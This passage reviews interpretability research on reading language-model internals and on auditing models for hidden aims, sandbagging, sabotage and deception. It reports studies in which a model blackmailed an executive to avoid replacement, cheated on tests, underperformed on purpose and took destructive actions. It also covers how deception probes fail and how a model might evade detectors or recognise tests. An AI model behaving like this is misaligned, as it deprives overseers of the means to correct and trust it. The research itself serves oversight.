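The further training rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUCs were between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 after the training. If only a rotation of θ affected a probe, and the two groups of requests formed equal round clouds, the probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% for 30°. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, which was more than cos θ in every case. Part of the rotation was probably in directions the probes ignore, as in the mice whose contexts stayed readable.

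A probe's false alarm rate can change even when its AUC stays stable. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound harmful when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled ones. An overseer who reused a probe would therefore have to reset the threshold, which requires labelled examples from the new model. Tsatsos also tested only whether a request was harmful, which is a property of the input, so the results don't show whether a probe for the model's own aims would transfer equally well.

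### Networks trained separately

Two networks that start from different random weights are more like two people, but they are harder to match by position. A face decoder moved between people by anatomy alone still does much better than chance, but a unit in one network has no counterpart in the same position in the other, so researchers must find the correspondence from the activations. Tsatsos cites earlier work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction that revealed the trigger worked for several such models built from the same base model, but not across different base models.

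Matching the activations first can help. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) learned a linear map between two small models and used it to move probes from one to the other. The probes worked reasonably well on most subjects, but were poor at identifying programming languages and human languages until they were retrained. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) aligned models using ordinary unlabelled text, which is far easier to obtain than 70 minutes of scanner recordings. The simplest probes transferred best, but aligning two models more closely did not guarantee better transfer, so an overseer would have to test each transferred probe directly.

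Feature dictionaries list directions in a network's activations that ideally each stand for one concept, but two dictionaries for the same network can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, made several dictionaries for one network from the same data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, only 30% of the features were shared. Since the network was the same each time, the differences came from the method.

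Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that this matters less than the 30% suggests. The features that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the network's output. The others mostly respond to rare, superficial details of the text, and each has little effect. Groups of them also tend to cover the same few dimensions in every dictionary, but each dictionary divides those dimensions into different features. An overseer may still worry about the features that don't recur, because a hidden aim that rarely becomes active could also have little effect on average.

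A dictionary made for one model sometimes still works after that model is trained further. In one comparison that Tsatsos describes, a dictionary made for the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting text, almost the same as the 99.01% for a dictionary made for the chat version itself. For an early Gemma model, the transfer worked poorly. In another study, of three model families, base features remained relevant after chat training but became active in different patterns. A feature that an overseer had labelled "fraud" in the base model might therefore still exist after further training but respond to different things.

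## How the inside of a trained network is read

Every method for interpreting a language model starts from numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. So they look for quantities inside the model that people can name, and then check whether the names are right.

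### One pass through a language model

Suppose a language model has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A program splits the line into tokens and converts each one into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each vector is the starting value of its token's residual stream, a running record that the model updates layer by layer.

Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information between tokens, so the stream at "it" can come to include something about the carrot. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's stream separately. The MLP contains the units that researchers call neurons. Each neuron calculates one number from the stream, its activation a, and adds a fixed vector w to the stream in proportion to that number:

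h_new = h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here h is the residual stream and n is the number of neurons in the MLP. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

Many methods use the residual stream because every layer reads from it and writes to it. An overseer can copy the stream after any layer, along with every neuron's activation. At the first layer, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic. By the last layer, it holds the network's prediction of the next token.

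### Probes and feature dictionaries

A linear probe estimates the probability p that an activation vector h has some property:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight in w. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, then adjust the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the rest. Probes take little compute to run, but they can learn anything that correlates with the labels.

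In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character in a dialogue was feeling. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 71% of the time when the character expressed the emotion and 76% when the character hid it, compared with about 7% by chance. But when the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. They suspect the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues, a problem an overseer would not have noticed from the accuracy figures alone.

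A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions d, called features, and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Training minimizes

‖h − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

where fᵢ is how active feature i is. The first part measures how badly the sum reconstructs h, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The dictionary usually has more features than h has numbers, so the same vector can have several descriptions.

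Suppose h has only two numbers, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for money, (0, 1) for secrecy and (0.6, 0.8) for bribery. The vector (3, 4) is exactly 3 times money plus 4 times secrecy, and also exactly 5 times bribery. The penalty is 7λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so training favours the bribery description. The network itself might still process money and secrecy separately and never use the combination.

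The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate each feature most and guesses what they have in common. Features can also do badly in tests of whether changing them changes the model's behaviour. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that, in three families of open models, groups of neurons that are active together steered the output more effectively than sparse autoencoders did.

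### Tracing causes and changing them

An attribution graph estimates which features caused a particular output. For a feature with activation f and an output token with score y, the attribution is

f × ∂y/∂f

The derivative ∂y/∂f is how much the score would rise per unit of increase in the feature, for small increases. If a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the score, its attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Researchers can do the same calculation between features in different layers and draw the results as a graph that runs from the prompt to the answer. Because the derivative describes small changes, the estimate can be wrong about the effect of switching the feature off.

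In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes the carrot couplet. They found that the model represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", at the end of the first line, before writing any of the second. An overseer hopes to see a model's plan before the model carries it out, and this is a small example.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph to explain an error by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still processing the question. The model's answer drew on both this early result and the tool's output,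 but more strongly on the early result. The graph covers only one answer to one prompt.

Steering tests a proposed cause by changing it. Researchers choose a direction v, often by subtracting the average activation on text without a concept from the average on text with it. They then add v to the stream as the model runs:

h_new = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The strength α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of h, so α = 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as h. If adding the direction for a concept makes the model behave accordingly, the direction influences the behaviour and is not just correlated with it.

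### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues combined reading and steering in their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

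The resulting vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to its wording. In one test, a cheerful user says that a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has worked and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000 and kept the rest of the text the same, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The vectors' main direction of variation also correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by this, since the model learned from human writing.

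The steering results are harder to explain as an effect of vocabulary. In one staged scenario, the model is a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to 0%. In programming tasks with tests the model could pass only by cheating, cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as steering with the "desperate" vector went from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some of the cheating transcripts showed no sign of desperation, so an overseer reading only the text would have missed the cause.

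The names only partly predict the model's behaviour. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. A moderate amount of "angry" increased it, but with a larger amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead. The researchers had to use an early version of the model for this scenario because the final version too often identified it as a test.

The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or next few words, whether it belongs to the assistant or to someone else, such as a character in a story. The researchers found no vector for a mood that lasts through a conversation. If the payments clerk were a language model and its "desperate" vector became active, the overseer would have to check whether the clerk was reading a desperate email from a customer. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

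### Turning activations into words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text. Anthropic's researchers measured how small changes in one layer's stream affect the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table J for each layer. The list comes from

softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the table that normally converts the final stream into scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, although neither was in the prompt or the answer. The lens covers only words that are single tokens, and its lists are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

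Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce whole paragraphs instead. Their method trains two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to recover h. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructed vector. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of what a model might be processing in each passage.

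At the end of the carrot line, the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited one description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled. The description therefore captured, imprecisely, something the model used to choose the rhyme.

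The descriptions can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Its descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

The method's weakness is confabulation. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. Among the claims that researchers could check against the text, 64% of those about its theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those naming a person or thing and 24% of those giving a detail. If the clerk's activations produced the description "planning a secret transfer to Malta", the overseer should be more confident that the clerk is planning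 something secret than that it involves Malta. Claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

The critique's main experiment trained descriptions for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, starting from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The reconstructions were almost as accurate as with normal summaries, explaining 68% of the variation in the activations instead of 70%, even though 99.3% of the claims were implausible. Even with normal summaries, training lowered the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. One likely reason reconstruction stays accurate is that the last paragraph of a description, which usually quotes the latest words correctly, provides most of what the reconstructor needs. Larger models do much better, but accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that a description is true. Brain decoders that rely on language models have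 a similar problem, since fluent output can hide a weak signal.

### Whether single neurons mean anything

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0. The same year, OpenAI researchers could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined, even by their most generous measure.

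The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons. This is possible because directions in high-dimensional spaces are usually close to perpendicular. In a space with 1,600 dimensions, for example, 99% of randomly chosen pairs are within about 4° of a right angle, so a network can fit in far more than 1,600 directions that barely interfere. Each neuron would then help represent many unrelated concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated things, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it.

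In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that he and other researchers had misread the early evidence. He traced much of the confusion in the old image network to its architecture. After ordinary improvements, with the same network size and training data, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He also studied neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron could still have two unrelated jobs, one at each pole.

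Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's role grows. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of texts might think the combination was arbitrary. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran more systematic tests in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a Qwen model in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using the description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether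 a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy, because the alternatives were random passages. Few random passages have anything to do with Colorado, for example, so a rough description of a Colorado neuron would be enough.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published in November, covers what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts do seem to be spread across neurons, since it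 usually takes changes to many of them before the model gets a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced causes directly through the neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied safety uses in a companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

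Critics doubt how far the results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

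The evidence now favours reading neurons directly, at least as a starting point. However, individual neurons are much easier to understand than what they do together. The Qwen experiment kept 320 neurons in each layer, so a model with 40 layers would have 12,800 activations to explain for every token. An overseer might label each one correctly and still not know whether together they formed a plan.

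### Single neurons in brains

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brains. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described a neuron in an epilepsy patient that responded to various photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston but not to the photographs they showed of other people. The neuron was later found to respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, too. This resembles the related offshoots that Cammarata describes. But in the prefrontal cortex, which helps form plans, many neurons respond to combinations of things, such as a particular object at a particular stage of a task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. The payments clerk's thoughts about a familiar person might therefore be easier to read from single neurons than the clerk's plans.

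The 2026 results don't automatically transfer to an emulation. Cammarata found that changes in architecture can make neurons much easier to read, but redesigning the clerk's brain in this way would make it a different brain. Shone and Dunlap's approach also depends on the residual stream. Each neuron in a language model adds one fixed vector to this record, which all later layers share, so researchers can check which words the vector makes more likely. A neuron in the brain has about 2,000 synapses on average, which lead to many different cells, and there is no shared record or vocabulary for interpreting its output.

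Finding out what activates each neuron would be much more expensive too. Tigges and colleagues drew on a collection of 10 billion tokens. An emulated clerk reading non-stop at 250 words a minute would need about 57 years to read that much, at a cost of some $20 billion at Binder's $40,000 an hour. An overseer would have to manage with far fewer examples. Reading the synaptic weights might reduce the number needed. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron in GPT-2 that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. The researchers found such neurons from the weights and one sample text, which didn't have to activate them. Something similar could help an overseer find a disposition that has never been active, but GPT-2 is tiny and this neuron is in its first layer, close to the input.

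### How much of the computation is explained

No single figure measures how much of a language model researchers understand. The available figures measure different things.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Variation in one layer's activations that the written descriptions recover | 60–80% |
| Anthropic | Share of Claude's internal activity in the concepts that the J-lens reads | Less than 10% |
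| Tigges and colleagues | Repairable damage from removing a neuron that a simulation based on its description repairs | 73% |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles not yet understood | 2–4% |

The J-lens figure, which *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* quotes from the company, understates what the method captures, because the concepts it covers seem to matter more than their share of the activity. When they are suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with complex reasoning. The figure for written descriptions overstates how accurate they are. It measures how well a second model can rebuild the activations from the descriptions, and the critique showed that this is possible even when the descriptions are almost entirely false.

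Averages are also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If a model plans a theft in one conversation out of a million, an interpretation could miss the relevant activity without changing any of these figures. The missing 20% to 40% of the variation may or may not include what the overseer is looking for.

Cost also limits coverage. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. The main stage of training a system to write these descriptions for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about $1,150 at the $2 per chip-hour that Binder assumes for emulations. The same amount would run an emulation for less than two minutes.

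The most basic failure is finding meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and asked it to judge the emotions of people in photographs. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. If a scan covers 50,000 spots and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false match, about 50 will appear to respond by chance.

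Méloux and colleagues report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This may be partly because text has its own structure, much of which survives in a random network's activations. They propose treating every interpretation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. If a probe for disloyalty did as well on a network with random weights as on the clerk, the overseer would know that the probe was detecting something in the text rather than in the clerk.

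## How well hidden aims can be found in a network

The most direct way to test an inspection method is to give a network a hidden aim and see whether someone who doesn't know the aim can find it. Researchers can train a network to behave in almost any way, including ways its users would object to. They call such networks model organisms, after the mice and flies that biologists breed for experiments. In an auditing game, one group trains the models and a second group investigates them without knowing how they were trained. The first group knows the right answer, whereas researchers who scan a person seldom know for certain what that person intends.

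### Auditing games

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the program that graded its answers in training, and to hide this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder. But the teams also had other techniques, so the result doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped.

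Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder by mixing three innocent models with two sandbaggers, which did worse on tests of ability than they could have. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and run deception probes on their activations. The team classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three innocent models. The probes were more useful than the transcripts and detected deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests, but they also gave false alarms on innocent models with odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and five models are too few to give reliable error rates.

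An auditor can detect a saboteur without access to the model's internals when the model makes no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two innocent versions. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results, and classified every model correctly. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but summaries and averages obscured this evidence.

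Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, because comparing tools fairly takes more games than people have time to play. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours and not admit it. The behaviours included flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times with each tool, or 896 times per tool. An audit succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

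| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many passages of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the auditor's side supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model while steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

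The three best tools need no access to activations. They use a second AI model to write many prompts that take the network out of its usual role. One network gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. When prompted to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor used this clue to find the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the network and 14 of 16 of another. None of the tools that examine the network's activations helped with this behaviour.

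Internal tools helped with some models. The models that were easiest to investigate had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against admitting it. In this group, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. For models that had learned from example conversations instead, the rate stayed at about 34%. For models with the stronger training against admitting their behaviour, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

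The auditor was part of the problem. For a network that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made the auditor do worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued these false leads. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their written descriptions of activations to AI auditors, which investigated the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. These auditors found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than auditors with other tools, and could do so without seeing the data used to train the aim into it.

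How much internal access helps also depends on the aim. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical models and had an AI auditor examine 163 of the models. All three internal tools improved the auditor's results on race bias, but steering towards honesty lowered its average score on age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Auditors without internal tools did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

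On this evidence, access to a network's internals sometimes helps to find hidden aims, but it does not reliably work better than a well-designed conversation. An overseer who suspects that a language model working as the payments clerk has a hidden aim should try both.

### Aims that nobody planted

Planting an aim leaves traces that ordinary training may not. Researchers usually take a finished model and train it further on thousands of examples of one behaviour. This shifts its activations even on text that has nothing to do with the behaviour. An auditor who also has the original model can measure the shift:

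δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Here h_before and h_after are the activations of the original and the retrained model at the same point in the same text. The auditor then converts δ into words or steers the model with it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that δ revealed the purpose of the training in 33 models ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. It also warns that these signals are "artificially strong" compared with those of realistic training, which has many purposes at once.

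Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way a model is given a quirk affects how easily the quirk can be found. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven different ways, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An AI investigator then tried to identify each quirk using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on average. Its success rate was 16.3% for new models trained on the first models' answers, and 10.8% for models that acquired the quirk during a standard stage of training in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. This last method is the closest to how an aim might arise by accident.

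The best results in the study also required the original model for comparison. If the payments clerk had become disloyal gradually throughout its training, the overseer might have no loyal earlier version to compare it with.

More realistic planting doesn't always make an aim harder to find, however. Crude training can damage a model's general abilities, and Wang and colleagues found that this damage can also hide the aim. They re-examined 19 of the quirky models with a method that converts activations directly into likely words. The method revealed more about the quirks of models that had kept more of their general knowledge. In the medical models that stayed closer to the original, it revealed more about a racial bias but less about a sex bias.

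Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the program's inputs, "max" and "min", caused most of these errors. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The researchers collected many such edits, including some that made little difference. They then showed another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Letting this model consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or written descriptions of the activations did not improve its predictions.

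Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong there. In the natural cases, the cause was already in the conversation, and the auditor needed to know how it was connected to the behaviour. The written descriptions made such a connection explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The researchers reviewed four published successes of the written descriptions, including the English prompts that Claude answered in Russian. In each case, an AI model could guess the cause from an account of the behaviour alone.

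These results suggest that a network's everyday conduct is hard to explain from its activations. They are less decisive about whether disloyalty can be detected this way. A standing plan to steal might be active even when nothing in the conversation called for it, and it would then stand out as planted secrets do. To find out, researchers would need a confirmed case of such an aim that nobody had planted.

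### What a high score on deception leaves out

A deception probe is meant to alert an overseer while a working model is being deceptive. *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents using software tools under pressure, tested probes for falsifying information, concealing it and giving evasive answers. The falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns would trigger the alarm, it caught 56.8% of the task runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. A combined detector for all three kinds of deception had an AUC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of cases at the 2% setting. Most of the examples involved falsification, so the test provides less evidence about the other two.

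The false alarm rate also looks better than it is, because it is measured per turn while the hit rate is measured per run. Suppose an honest clerk takes 20 turns to finish a task, and each turn has an independent 2% chance of setting off the alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If one run in a hundred were deceptive, fewer than 2% of the flagged runs would be deceptive. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so fewer honest runs would be flagged, but an overseer would still need to know the rate per run.

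The deceptive runs came from Google's Gemini, but the researchers took the activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records of those runs. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in GLM-4.7-Flash's representation of the records, not in Gemini's own internal state. Such a probe could still be useful for flagging deception.

Probes can also fail on behaviour unlike their training examples, as they did with the double negatives in the sandbagging game. And if developers train a network against a detector, the network may learn to avoid triggering it without becoming honest.

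### Whether anyone has an example of sincere deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a deception probe properly. The dangerous kind of deception is strategic, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, as a poker player does when bluffing. Much misleading behaviour is simpler. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, with no thought of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably also repeating a learned response, rather than trying to make them believe something false.

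Role-play also makes it doubtful whether a model's false answer is deception, since an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience. In one scenario from a test called MASK, a model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer that the test was designed to provoke, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly said no.

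Prompts may also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. Researchers who label its claims to be Qwen as lies are assuming that it still believes it is Gemini.

Smith and colleagues consider several replies. One is to look for any statement a model believes to be false, whatever the model's motive. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them should also catch strategic lies, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. Another is to use the model's written reasoning, since a written plan to mislead someone is a fairly clear label. This works for current models, but a probe tested only on these cases might have learned to detect talk about deceiving, and would then miss a model that deceived without writing about it.

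Researchers could instead train a known belief into a model and then give it a reason to lie. They would have to check that the belief had taken hold, usually by asking the model, but asking stops working once the model is trained to lie about it. Studying AI agents that take real actions looks more promising to me, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. Even then, its motive may be unclear. One of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained wrote in its reasoning that refusing an improper request might earn it trust for later sabotage. This looks strategic, but the model's training had included documents describing it as a saboteur, so it may have been playing the part.

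The last reply is that a probe trained on simple deception may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they object that nobody can show the probe works without clear examples of strategic deception, and an overseer would need to show this before halting a deployment because the probe raised an alarm.

A probe trained on perfectly labelled examples of deception could still miss other cases, because deception may have no common internal cause. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, even though no part of the program represents a discovered attack, because it finds each move through a general search. A network might likewise deceive people in many situations without any internal state that all the deceptions share.

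### Internal evidence before release

Anthropic has used audits and internal readings to help decide how far to trust new models. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it investigated the model for tendencies that included hidden goals, as Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. In 2026, its internal readings have often addressed the narrower question of whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in actual use, so an overseer learns most from tests the model doesn't recognise. If the model doesn't mention its suspicion, the overseer has to look for it in the activations.

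During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of the model's activations sometimes referred to a test when the model's own text did not. They had no direct way to confirm what the model believed, but they found that such descriptions were more common for test conversations than for real ones, and that rewriting a test to be more realistic made them rarer. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, since a method that merely responded to artificial-sounding prompts would produce them too.

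Changing the activations is a stronger test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for cases where Claude Mythos recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed the internal representations involved to see whether the model's behaviour changed. If a model behaves worse when this recognition is suppressed, some of its good behaviour in the test probably depended on it.

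The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 describes the model's rates of test recognition and of reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized". Digital Applied (2026), a second-hand summary of the card, puts hidden awareness of being graded at about 24%, but only for training episodes in programming environments where cheating the grader was a particular risk. According to the summary, this awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself. Models also openly mention suspicions that they are being tested, and Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that it did so significantly more often than earlier models.

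The Mythos 5 card also reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A similar finding about the clerk could help its overseer tell whether it broke a rule knowingly or by mistake. But the analyses covered misconduct that the testers could already see, and it is harder to detect an intention before anyone has acted on it.

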